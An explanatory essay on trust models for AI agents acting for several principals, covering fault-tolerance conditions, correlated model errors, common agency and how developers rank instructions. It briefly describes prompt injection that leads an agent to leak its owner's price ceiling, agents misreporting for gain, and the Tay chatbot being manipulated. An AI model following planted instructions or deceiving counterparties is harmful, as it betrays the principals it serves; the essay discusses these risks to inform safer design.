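# Open problems in trust models for multi-agent systems with several principals

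## What is a trust model, and who are the principals?

A trust model is a statement of who relies on whom, for what, on what evidence, and what happens if that reliance is misplaced. Security engineers write trust models for payment networks and computer systems. Trust models take a new form with AI agents, because people and companies have begun to send their agents to deal with other parties' agents, whose instructions and inner workings they cannot see.

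### Agents, principals and trust domains

Here, an AI agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step towards its task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and plans again. The surrounding software turns the model's text into actions and can stop the loop where a person must approve the next step. Because of this loop, an agent takes steps that its owner never listed in advance. It also reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or message and the agent treats it as an instruction.

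*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for coordination between agents, defines a principal as the party that an agent acts for and must answer to. This may be a person, a team, an organisation or an automated system with delegated authority. Reid and colleagues use the word only for humans and organisations, which is safer because a program cannot bear a loss or answer a complaint. Security engineers use the word far more loosely. *What Is Security Engineering?* (Anderson, 2020) defines a principal as anything that takes part in a security system, including a laptop, a smartcard or a cryptographic key, so an agent would itself be a principal.

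Qian and colleagues define a system as multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. The number of agents is irrelevant, so a hundred agents that all answer to one firm form a single-principal system. In their example, two engineers, Alice and Bob, share a code repository. Alice's agent starts fixing a bug in how login tokens expire, which involves two files. Meanwhile, Bob's agent starts removing duplicated login code from the same two files and a third. The result may be a merge conflict, a silent overwrite or, worst, a merged version that looks plausible but is inconsistent. Alice and Bob are on the same team, so a manager could presumably settle the matter, but they still count as independent because neither can give orders to the other's agent. Reid and colleagues similarly count a division or even a single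 team as an "organisation" if it is its own governing authority.

A trust domain is the set of agents and services that one authority governs under one policy. According to Qian and colleagues, agents inside it can assume that the others are correct, mean well and follow the same policies, and the principal can settle any disagreement by decree. None of this holds for a counterparty, which is an agent, or its principal, on the other side of an interaction. The counterparty may have different goals, a different tolerance for risk or a reason to misreport. Each side also keeps its own logs, so the two must cooperate even to find out what happened.

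### A buyer, a seller and a marketplace

Suppose a company needs 40 office chairs. It tells its purchasing agent to spend at most $8,000, not to reveal that limit, and to get the chairs delivered by 3 July. A furniture wholesaler's sales agent has the stock figures and the lowest price the wholesaler will accept. The two agents meet on an online marketplace. The marketplace's operator registers the accounts, carries the messages, ranks the offers, publishes ratings and holds the buyer's money until the chairs arrive.

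The buyer and seller both want a sale but have opposing interests in the price. The operator earns a commission, so it has an interest of its own. It can expel either agent, but it cannot order the purchasing agent to pay more or the sales agent to accept less. The system is therefore multi-principal even though one company runs the premises. Either agent may also delegate part of its job, which means passing on a task together with some authority to carry it out. For example, the purchasing agent might ask a carrier's agent to book a delivery slot and let it commit the buyer to a time.

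### Three meanings of "trust"

In much of the social sciences, trust is a belief about somebody. The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave an influential version in 1988: to trust people is to think it probable enough that they will do something helpful, or at least harmless, for cooperation with them to be worth considering. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that such a number hides whatever produced it. They concede a point to the economist Oliver Williamson, who wanted to drop the word from the study of commerce: if trust were only a probability, "trust" would indeed add nothing. But people who decide whether to rely on someone ask about particular things, above all whether the other is competent and whether the other is inclined to do the task. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore build the degree of trust that X has in Y, for a given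 task, out of separate beliefs:

degree of trust = C(opportunity) × C(ability) × C(will do it)

Each C is the strength, from 0 to 1, of one of X's three beliefs about Y: that Y has the opportunity to do the task, that Y is able to do it, and that Y will do it. If Y is an agent with intentions, the last factor splits into the belief that Y intends to do the task and the belief that Y will persist in it.

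Suppose the buyer puts 0.95 on the seller's opportunity to deliver, 0.95 on its ability and 0.6 on its will, giving a product of about 0.54. Swapping the figures for ability and will leaves the product unchanged but changes the sensible response. Doubt about will calls for a contract or a penalty, while doubt about ability calls for another supplier or a simpler order. Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone assume. That assumption is doubtful between rivals, since a seller who finds an opportunity to send worse chairs unnoticed may lose the will to send good ones. In their model, the decision also depends on a limit on acceptable damage, because some losses are too large to risk however unlikely they are.

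*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004), a survey of work on earlier kinds of software agent, limits trust to cases where the other party could gain more by defecting. It defines trust as the belief that this party will still do what it says, or will reciprocate. Castelfranchi and Falcone had already rejected this kind of restriction because people also rely on partners who share their goal. The company buying chairs has reason to reject it too, because a sales agent with nothing to gain from cheating can still misread the order and delay the chairs just as much.

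"Trusted" can also mean that an agent has permission to act, for example because the company has given it a payment card or a website lets it in. Reid and colleagues discuss this as authorisation, which means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. Permission doesn't show whether an agent is competent, since a careless owner can grant it to an incompetent agent and a retailer can refuse it to an excellent one.

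The security engineer's sense of "trust" is the least intuitive. Anderson uses a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. He calls an NSA employee caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat "trusted but not trustworthy". Engineers start with a guarantee and list the parts it depends on. Those are the trusted parts, and because each one is a point of exposure, a careful designer wants as few as possible. For philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust applies only where there is no guarantee, since nobody needs to trust a person who is certain to come through.

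Researchers who study agents draw on all of these traditions, often without saying which. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) is a British public funding programme for agents that must work among parties with opposing interests. When applicants asked which sense of trust ARIA meant, the agency replied that it largely meant the security sense, but would consider the social senses if an applicant could show that they were a bottleneck.

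The wholesaler's sales agent shows that an agent can be trusted in one sense but not in the others. The buyer has never dealt with it and has no view of its honesty, so the buyer does not trust it in the sense of belief. It also has no permission to use the buyer's card or files. But once the purchasing agent accepts its statement that 40 chairs are in stock and turns down every other offer, delivery by 3 July depends on that statement. The sales agent is then trusted in Anderson's sense, although nobody decided to trust it. A better opinion of the seller would not remove this dependence, but keeping a second offer open until the chairs ship would, because a false stock figure would then cause some delay without putting the delivery date at risk.

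### What each party must assume

A trust assumption is a condition that must be true for a system's guarantee to hold. A typical example from computer science is "at most one of these four agents is faulty". The chair purchase rests on assumptions about particular parties, and the evidence for them can include credentials, attestations and reputation. A credential is a checkable record that its holder has a certain identity, property or permission, such as the right to place orders for the company. An attestation is a signed statement that a claim is true, such as an auditor's statement that the sales agent passed a test. Reputation is an estimate of how an agent will behave, based on reports of its past behaviour. It becomes unreliable after a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent identities and, for example, writes all of its own reviews.

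| Who relies | On whom | For what | On what evidence | If the reliance is misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its purchasing agent | Staying under $8,000, hiding the ceiling, ignoring instructions planted in listings | Its own tests and logs | The company overpays or reveals its ceiling |
| Buyer | Seller and sales agent | Real stock, an honest description, an offer the wholesaler will honour | Ratings, credentials, past orders | Wrong chairs, late chairs or none |
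| Seller | Its sales agent | Staying above the lowest price, promising only what is in stock | Its own tests and logs | A sale at a loss, or a broken promise |
| Seller | Buyer and purchasing agent | Authority to place the order, a payment that stands | A credential, a payment authorisation | Chairs shipped on an order the company disowns |
| Buyer and seller | Marketplace | Unaltered messages, fair ranking, genuine ratings, release of the money at the right time | Terms of service, the operator's record | Lost money, or a market that favours someone else |
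| Marketplace | Buyer and seller | One real party behind each account, no private deal to avoid the commission | Registration checks, transaction records | Worthless ratings, lost income |

The evidence is best where a party relies on its own agent and sparser for other kinds of reliance. Buyer and seller also both assume that their agents read the order in the same way, which neither can check alone. If the delivery date appears as 03-07, one agent may read it as 3 July and the other as 7 March, a mistake that Reid and colleagues illustrate with an order for coffee.

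Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish individual-level trust, which is an agent's beliefs about its partners, from system-level trust, where the rules of an interaction force participants to behave in a trustworthy way. System-level trust still depends on who relies on the rules and for what. In an ordinary ascending auction, bidders can trust the auctioneer not to tamper with bids because everyone hears them, but the auctioneer can't rely on the auction to reveal what the goods are worth to the bidders, because the winner only has to go slightly above the last bid.

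### Three governance settings

How much two parties must trust without checking depends on which rules bind them both. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, based on the minimum common governance between any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. Trust rests on provenance, because the organisation knows where each agent came from and what it may do. The chair purchase would be an example if the company's purchasing agent ordered from the company's own warehouse agent. Errors can still pass from one agent to the next, but a single authority can inspect, correct or stop every agent.

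Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with a common framework. An agreement binds the principals, and shared infrastructure (message formats, identity systems, monitoring) connects the agents. Trust is mediated, meaning that each side relies on the framework to hold the other to its commitments. The participants may write the rules together or accept those of a single host, and their interests may coincide or diverge. In the chair marketplace, for example, there is a single host and the participants' interests diverge.

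Open environments have no central authority and no framework that both sides can presume. The buyer's agent would be in this position if it searched the web and began to bargain with an unknown seller's agent. Counterparties distrust each other by default, and each must contain and check every interaction, so neither trusts anything it has not verified. Agents can recover some common ground if their operators voluntarily adopt the same standards. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance because several independent authorities share one domain. Verification is difficult because, although the cryptographic standards exist, agents have no widely trusted public service for identities and claims comparable to Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. Without one, an agent must judge a counterparty by its behaviour, and a hostile seller can fill small orders faithfully and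 then cheat on a large one.

### How far such systems are in use

Systems with an agent on each side were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two dominant patterns: productivity agents inside a firm, whose output a person or a program can check, and tightly limited agents that deal with customers. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. In trade, the agent often deals with a person. Pactum's software, for example, negotiates with human suppliers on behalf of Walmart within set limits. The consultations covered a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, so they are better evidence that these patterns exist than of how widespread they are.

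Shopping has since moved furthest towards the chair example. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides see that an agent made the purchase. Retailers disagree about which agents to admit. Amazon blocks outside agents (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*, 2026), while Walmart announced a gateway and terms of service for them in October (MediaPost, *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail*, 2026). Walmart's terms move its shop from the open setting towards the federated one. Customers are moving more slowly than retailers. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) described the holiday season as "more dress rehearsal than debut" and reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle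 transactions for them. The 23% figure does not separate belief from permission, since a person may think an agent competent and still refuse to give it a payment card.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a trial called *Project Deal* in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude models traded employees' belongings for a week and struck 186 deals, and people then handed over the goods. NDTV reported that there were 69 participants with $100 each. The agents could trade, but the trial was a weak test of trust because the participants were colleagues and one company supplied every agent and ran the marketplace.

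Agents also meet without anyone planning it. Consumers can run general-purpose agents such as the open-source OpenClaw without approval from a risk department, and these agents already act as "users" of customer-service systems. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm may wrongly class its customer-service system as under its sole governance. The firm built and tested its service agent for human customers, but that agent is now dealing with an agent that answers to someone else.

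## Why can several principals not share one set of trust assumptions?

Computer scientists have studied for more than forty years how a group can act together when some of its members may lie. Their results are exact, but most start from a single assumption about who may fail, which one designer makes for everyone. The chair purchase has no such designer. The buyer and the wholesaler worry about each other, and either may doubt the marketplace.

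### At most f of n are faulty

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes several generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must agree on a plan, although traitors among them may tell different generals different things. Computer scientists have since used "Byzantine" for any component that may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously.

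With ordinary messages, the generals can always agree only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. For n participants, of whom at most f may be faulty, this means n > 3f. Three generals therefore cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". One of the two is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He has to obey the commander, who may be loyal. The other lieutenant would have to obey an order to retreat for the same reason, so a treacherous commander can split them by sending each a different order.

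Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport an order that the commander signed. However, this result also requires participants to detect when a message is missing. On the internet, a silent agent may be faulty or just slow, so the limit returns even with signatures. If f of the n agents may never answer, anyone who waits for more than n − f replies may wait forever. Two parties may therefore act on different sets of n − f replies, which have at least n − 2f senders in common. Up to f of those senders may be faulty and tell each party something different. The overlap is certain to include an honest sender only if n − 2f > f, which again gives n > 3f.

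A quorum is a set of participants whose agreement is enough for a decision. *Simplified SCP* (Mazières, Losa and Gafni, 2019) summarises the standard design, in which a system that tolerates f faulty participants has 3f + 1 participants in total and quorums of 2f + 1. Four agents can tolerate one fault because each quorum has three members, any two quorums share two, and at least one of those two is honest.

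Parties who agree about who may fail can still disagree about quorum size. *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network* (Mazières, 2019) gives the trade-off for n participants and quorums of size T. Contradictory decisions remain impossible with up to 2T − n − 1 faults (safety), and the group can still decide with up to n − T faults (liveness). Ten agents with quorums of seven can tolerate three faults in both respects. Quorums of nine prevent contradictory decisions with up to seven faults, but two silent agents can stop the group from deciding. A wholesaler afraid of selling the same chairs twice would prefer nine, while a buyer with a deadline might prefer seven.

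### Groups that fail together

Limiting faults only by their number, f, assumes that all participants are interchangeable. In *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1997) objected that break-ins are not independent, since servers with the same administrator or identical software may be compromised together. They replaced f with a list of fail-prone sets, the largest groups that may be faulty at the same time. For example, a designer might assume that at most one local cluster of servers is faulty at any moment, however many servers it contains. The rule n > 3f then becomes Q³, which requires that no three fail-prone sets together include every participant.

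Such a list can cover the possibility that all of the wholesaler's agents turn on the buyer at once, but everyone must accept the same list. Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues (2007) call this unnatural in *Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust*. Two parties may have opposite beliefs about a third, and a common list may force a party to agree to be completely untrusted. The wholesaler, for example, is unlikely to accept a list that says all of its own agents might be dishonest.

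Guarding against every principal's suspicions at once can demand too much. In an example from Damgård and colleagues, party 1 distrusts only party 2, party 2 only party 3, and party 3 only party 1. The combined list of possible faults contains {1}, {2} and {3}, which together cover everyone, so Q³ fails. If each party keeps its own list, they can still broadcast messages reliably in the paper's model, where messages arrive on a known schedule. The guarantee covers only the parties whose lists include the actual faults.

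### Each party with its own list

Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, extended this idea to networks that may delay messages for any length of time. They proved that suitable quorums exist exactly when the parties' lists satisfy a condition called B³. For any two parties, take a set that one fears, a set that the other fears, and a set contained in feared sets of both. These three must never together include every participant:

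for all i and j, all Fᵢ in Lᵢ, all Fⱼ in Lⱼ, and all Fᵢⱼ in both Lᵢ* and Lⱼ*: Fᵢ ∪ Fⱼ ∪ Fᵢⱼ ≠ P

P is the set of all participants, Lᵢ is party i's list of fail-prone sets, and Lᵢ* contains those sets and all their subsets. Party i may have to act without hearing from Fᵢ, and party j without hearing from Fⱼ. The participants they both hear from must include someone outside Fᵢⱼ, a set in both Lᵢ* and Lⱼ* whose members both parties accept might be lying.

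Suppose that agents 1 and 2 serve company A, agents 4 and 5 serve company B, and agent 3 belongs to a neutral marketplace. The five keep a joint record of agreed prices. A fears that agents 4 and 5 may fail together, and B fears the same of agents 1 and 2. These two sets share no agent and leave out agent 3, so the condition holds. A can act once it has heard from agents 1, 2 and 3, and B can act once it has heard from agents 3, 4 and 5, so agent 3 is in both groups.

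B then learns that the marketplace's owner has invested in A, and comes to fear {1, 2, 3}. Together, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} include every agent. B now relies only on its own agents while A still relies on 1, 2 and 3, so the two sides could record different prices for the same order. No quorum system can satisfy both assumptions, even though each is coherent alone and B's new one may well be more accurate.

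A milder doubt has the same effect. If both sides accept only that agent 3 might fail by itself, {3} becomes a possible failure set for both, and it adds the agent missing from {4, 5} and {1, 2}.

| A's side fears | B's side fears | Agents left over | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {4, 5} | {1, 2} | 3 | Yes |
| {4, 5} | {1, 2, 3} | None | No |
| {4, 5} or {3} | {1, 2} or {3} | None | No |

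Agent 3 is therefore a trusted component in the security engineering sense, and the arrangement works only while both sides trust that agent. MPAC, the coordination protocol from Qian and colleagues, similarly depends on a single session coordinator to order all changes to shared state.

A party whose own trust assumptions are correct can also be harmed by another party's incorrect ones. Cachin and Tackmann call an honest participant "wise" if its assumptions cover the actual faults and "naïve" if they do not. In one of their examples, five servers store copies of a value. The server that writes the value assumes that at most one of the others is faulty, but two are. It writes a new value and stops after four confirmations, two of them from the faulty servers. The server that later reads the value missed this update. It is wise, because its assumptions allowed for those two faults, and it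 accepts three matching replies as enough. It gets the old value from its own copy and from the two faulty servers, so it accepts outdated information. In a purchase, the buyer's protection could similarly depend on whether the seller's assumptions are correct.

### Federated agreement in practice

*The Stellar Consensus Protocol* (Mazières, 2016) describes a model called federated Byzantine agreement, in which participants choose whom to rely on without a central list. Each node names one or more quorum slices, which are sets of nodes whose agreement is enough to convince it. A quorum is a set of nodes that contains a slice for each of its members.

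Dependence can spread further than anyone intended. In a four-node example, node 1 needs only the agreement of nodes 2 and 3, but both of those also wait for node 4, so node 1 cannot proceed without node 4, which it never chose. In another example, two groups of three nodes share only node 7. If node 7 sends each group different information, the groups can reach contradictory decisions, just as A and B could if agent 3 lied to both.

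The Stellar payment network uses this model, and free choice at first made the network very centralised. Kim, Kwon and Kim found in *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* (2019) that the failure of two nodes run by the Stellar foundation would have stopped the whole network. Mazières accepted the criticism about centralisation but defended the preference for safety, arguing that spending the same digital money twice is far worse than a delayed payment. He also reported in April 2019 that no two nodes could halt the network any longer. According to *The security of the Coordicide* (2022), the network did halt that May, after many new nodes had joined in a short time and two nodes had crashed.

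Ripple, an older payment network, lets each validator choose a list of other validators to listen to. Cachin and Tackmann report that estimates of how much these lists must overlap rose from 20% to more than 40% and then to 90%. One counterexample shows that the protocol can get stuck unless the lists are practically identical. According to Mazières, users were reluctant to edit the default list, which gave whoever maintained it a great deal of power. Most participants adopted one organisation's trust assumptions, even though Ripple lets each participant choose its own.

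### Could someone merge the lists?

Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (*Symmetry all the way down*, 2026) ask what separate lists achieve that a well-chosen common list could not. They rank honest participants by "depth". A participant has depth 1 if at least one of its quorums contains only honest members. It has depth 2 if at least one of its quorums contains only honest members with depth 1 or more, and so on.

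Suppose that one of the three parties who distrust each other in a ring, party 2, is faulty. Party 1 feared that party 2 would fail, so it relies on itself and party 3. Party 3 feared only party 1, so it relies on itself and the faulty party 2. Party 3 therefore has depth 0 and party 1 has depth 1. A participant at depth 1 can take part in consistent broadcast, which ensures that no two such participants accept different messages from the same sender. For example, a seller could not get two such buyers to accept different stock figures, although some buyers might receive no figure. Consensus, in which everyone settles on one decision, needs a depth of at least 2, and the best known protocol for separate lists needs a depth of 10.

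Amores-Sesar and colleagues' main theorem is that a common list can handle every pattern of faults that leaves at least one participant at depth 2 or more, so separate lists offer no advantage for consensus. Their proof builds the common list by replacing each member of a quorum with one of that member's own quorums and joining the results. In the ring, the quorum of parties 1 and 3 grows to include party 2, because party 3 relies on party 2. The only common quorum contains all three parties, so the common list tolerates no faults.

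So parties with compatible fears could in theory share one set of assumptions, but the procedure works only if everyone knows everyone else's list. Disclosing these lists is a problem between commercial rivals, because Company B would have to announce that it suspects the marketplace of siding with A. Damgård and colleagues assume that parties publish their beliefs and do not consider this a problem. Parties may also lie about their lists or send different versions to different participants, as Amores-Sesar and colleagues point out. Company B could even block a system it disliked by reporting a list that makes the B³ condition fail.

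### Self-interest is different from breakdown

All of these models divide participants into honest and faulty ones. A sales agent that hides a defect to get a better price is not honest, but it is not faulty either, since it works exactly as its owner wants. In 2005, Amitanand Aiyer, Lorenzo Alvisi and colleagues proposed the BAR model to cover such cases. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic participants follow the protocol even against their own interest, and rational participants follow it only while it is in their interest. They tested the model on a backup service whose users store one another's files. A rational user of this service would prefer to have its own files stored without storing anyone else's.

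The BAR approach is to design rules under which self-interested parties do best by behaving honestly, and to reserve the fault limit f for participants that ignore their own interest. Treating every self-interested party as Byzantine would be safer, but it would leave hardly anyone to rely on. In the chair purchase, the buyer, the seller and the marketplace all have interests of their own, so f would be three out of three.

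For example, suppose the wholesaler can save $300 by sending cheaper chairs. Buyers notice one time in ten, and the penalty is then $2,000. The expected penalty is $200, so a rational wholesaler cheats. If the penalty were $4,000, the expected penalty would be $400 and cheating would no longer pay. Any other seller with the same costs would make the same choice, so a small change in the rules could take the number of cheats from none to all. A limit such as "at most one in four" describes broken machines reasonably well, but it poorly describes a market where everybody responds to the same prices.

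Language-model agents complicate the BAR model too. A designer using the model has to know what each participant gains and loses. A company's gains and losses may be fairly clear, but its agent's behaviour comes from training, instructions and whatever text the agent has read. A higher penalty changes that behaviour only if the company changes the instructions or the agent itself takes the penalty into account. The same agent may refuse a profitable lie in one deal and, after a prompt injection, reveal its owner's price ceiling in the next. It would count as altruistic in the first deal and Byzantine in the second, so a counterparty cannot assign it to one category permanently.

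### Agents with the same flaw

Malkhi and Reiter's warning about identical software applies with particular force to language models, because agents of rival companies may run on the same one. Suppose that three agents check whether a delivery matches the order, and the majority decides. Each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

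3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose that four of those five percentage points come from a flaw that all three share. In 4% of cases they are all wrong together, and their remaining errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 4% of the time, more than five times as often, although each checker looks exactly as good as before. More checkers barely help:

| Part of the 5% error that is shared | Correlation between two checkers' errors | Wrong majority, three checkers | Wrong majority, five checkers |
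|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 0.19 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 4 points | 0.79 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Measurements suggest that the bottom row may be closer to reality than the top one, even for models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77, with 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data barely changed the mean, to 0.78. The study concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

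The contrast with people may be overstated, because the human range comes from earlier research on different questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. An error in a probability also differs from a wrong verdict on a delivery, so the 0.77 figure should not be applied directly to the table.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options and errors spread evenly at random, this would happen a third of the time. The measure doesn't make two models look similar merely because both are accurate, but it ignores that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture,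 and between models that were individually more accurate. If each company picks the most accurate model it can find, its own agent improves, but the companies' agents become less independent as a group.

Shared flaws also change which sets of agents the parties should assume could fail together. In the example with five agents, A and B could no longer agree once both admitted that agent 3 might fail. Adding a second neutral agent, agent 6, would solve this if only one of the two neutral agents could fail at a time, because {4, 5}, {1, 2} and {3} leave out agent 6. But if agents 3 and 6 run on the same model and may fail together, both parties have to allow for {3, 6}, and the three sets again include every agent, so agent 6 adds cost without making the system more fault tolerant.

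The same reasoning applies to a whole market. If everyone accepts that any one model might fail everywhere it is used, then n and f in the rule n > 3f count models instead of individual agents. Tolerating one bad model would take at least four models whose failures do not coincide, however many agents the market has. Three suppliers would be too few even if their errors were independent.

### Stating an assumption about agents one cannot inspect

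Suppose company A assumes for its next deal that at most one of agents 3, 4 and 5 will be faulty. It would have to say what "faulty" means. Lamport and colleagues could define a traitor as a general who departs from the algorithm, but a language-model agent can send every message correctly and still accept a terrible offer or confirm a delivery that never arrived. Company A could count only violations that anyone can check, such as signing two contradictory statements. That would make the assumption clear but leave out bad judgement, which may be the more likely problem. Failures can also arise from the interaction between agents, as Reid and colleagues warn, so the deal might go wrong even if no single agent is at fault.

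A would then have to decide which agents might fail together. It knows who owns agents 4 and 5, but only B knows which models they run on, which outside services they use and when any of this changes. If B moved both agents to the model that A's own agents use, A's list of fail-prone sets would be out of date without A knowing.

Testing each agent separately would not show how often they fail together. If two agents are each wrong 5% of the time, they would both be wrong in 0.25% of cases if their errors were independent, but they could both be wrong in as many as 5%. Someone has to give them the same tasks and compare the results. Showing with 95% confidence that joint failures occur in fewer than one case in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a joint failure, and B has little reason to lend its agents to a rival for these trials. Even then, the result would apply only to the tasks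 tested. An attacker can search for a sentence that misleads every agent running on a given model, and past error rates are a poor guide to how often that will happen.

A could respond by assuming the worst about every agent it does not control, which would put {3, 4, 5} on its list. If B did the same, its list would contain {1, 2, 3}, and the two sets together would cover all five agents. The parties therefore need evidence from each other that lets them assume fewer possible faults. Amores-Sesar and colleagues leave open whether participants who know only their own lists can build a common system, even in a model where participants know what counts as a fault.

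## Whom should one agent obey when it serves several principals?

Principals who cannot agree on whose agents might fail could share a single agent. Strictly speaking, this is not a multi-principal system, because no principal has its own agent. But the principals still want different things, and each relies on the shared agent to give its wishes proper weight.

### Common agency

Economists call this situation common agency. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) analysed the case in which several principals independently try to influence the same agent. In a companion paper (1986), they give the example of a policymaker, whom everyone affected by a policy has a reason to influence. They also describe "delegated" common agency, in which several parties voluntarily give one agent the right to make certain decisions, as happens with a shared AI agent.

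Their main result concerns principals who offer rewards to an agent whose effort they cannot fully observe. Together, the principals pay only the minimum needed to bring about the action the agent takes, but that action may be the wrong one. Competing principals get an efficient action only if they could have obtained the ideal action at the ideal cost by acting together, which means that hidden effort caused no loss. When hidden effort does cause a loss, competition between the principals adds to it.

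Common agency is also harder to analyse than the case of one principal. With one principal, economists can simplify by assuming that the agent reports its private information under a suitable contract. This shortcut fails with several principals because how the agent judges each contract depends on what the other principals have offered.

A language model does not work for pay, so its principals have to compete through what they tell it. Each can overstate how urgent its task is, repeat a request, or claim that a superior approved it.

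### Why adding up preferences invites exaggeration

In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person and has to learn what that person wants from what they say or do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to N people with different preferences. The robot might maximise the sum of their payoffs, or the payoff of whoever does worst. Each person maximises only their own payoff, so people may gain by misleading the robot.

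Suppose Alice and Bob, the two engineers who share a code repository, now also share an agent that has to choose a release day. Each engineer divides ten points among three days, and the agent picks the day with the highest total.

| | Monday | Wednesday | Friday | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's true scores | 6 | 4 | 0 | |
| Bob's true scores | 0 | 4 | 6 | |
| Total if both are honest | 6 | 8 | 6 | Wednesday |
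| Total if only Alice exaggerates (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 4 | 6 | Monday |
| Total if both exaggerate | 10 | 0 | 10 | Monday or Friday, by coin toss |

If only Alice exaggerates, she gets a day worth 6 to her instead of 4, while Bob drops from 4 to 0. If both exaggerate, each can expect 3. If only Bob exaggerates, the agent chooses Friday, which is worth nothing to Alice. Alice therefore does better by exaggerating whether or not Bob does, and the same is true for Bob, yet both would be better off if both were honest than if both exaggerated.

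A different way of counting would not solve the problem in general. A rule is called straightforward if every participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In 1973, Allan Gibbard proved that if at least three outcomes are possible and people may have any preferences, the only straightforward rule that leaves nothing to chance is a dictatorship, in which one person chooses. Fickinger and colleagues apply this theorem to robots that learn from several people. They also apply Gibbard's 1978 extension to rules that use chance, which shows that such a rule is straightforward only if it is a lottery over rules that either limit the outcome to two options or let one person choose. For example, the agent could toss a coin to decide whether Alice or Bob picks the day. Neither would have a reason to lie, but each would get only 3 points on average, and the agent would never choose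 Wednesday.

The agent could ignore what people say and watch what they do, but they can exaggerate that too. Say Alice keeps the office at 19°C, Bob prefers 23°C, and the agent copies the average setting it observes. Bob can set 27°C while the agent is learning, which brings the average to exactly 23°C. In general, with N people, the best misleading demonstration is

own demonstration = N × own target − sum of the others' demonstrations

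In a follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that a person can compute the best demonstration quickly even for a widely used family of learning methods, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection against exaggeration. They compare such exaggeration to the 2016 case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters trained in less than a day to make racist comments.

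Bob has to sit in a hot office while he misleads the agent, and the follow-up paper builds on this discomfort. In its model, β is the weight people put on the direct consequences of their demonstration, compared with the consequences of what the robot does afterwards. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M, honest behaviour is best under every rule. Smaller values of β can also reduce manipulation. With three voters, three options and plurality voting, the share of preference profiles open to manipulation falls from a third at β = 0 to a ninth at β = 1.

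Typing an instruction takes almost no effort, so β is close to zero for most requests to a language model. Honest demonstrations can also leave out the information the agent most needs. If Alice and Bob each release on their favourite day, the agent sees Monday and Friday and never learns that Wednesday would suit them both fairly well. In the earlier paper, the robot decides who takes control and when, which is meant to reveal such second choices.

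### How developers rank instructions

AI developers have mostly avoided adding up preferences. Instead, they rank the sources of instructions, so that one party decides when instructions clash.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude should also weigh other people's interests, but not their instructions. The three types of principal are Anthropic, operators (mostly businesses that build products on Claude) and users, with trust declining roughly in that order. Within Anthropic's limits, an operator can change or restrict Claude's default behaviour and give users less freedom or more, up to the operator's own level. The order is "not a strict hierarchy", since operators cannot override certain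 things that users are entitled to and Claude may refuse even Anthropic's requests if they seem unethical.

A participant's rank depends on their role in the conversation. A Claude model that directs others acts as their operator or user, and it treats their replies as information, not as instructions. Longer chains raise further questions about how much authority each agent can pass on. An agent negotiating for the other side is not a principal. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side but not to represent its interests, and Claude need not follow the other agent's instructions. In the chair purchase, the purchasing agent would therefore learn the seller's deadline from the sales agent's message "accept by noon" but would not have to accept by then. The same applies to instructions in a web page or email.

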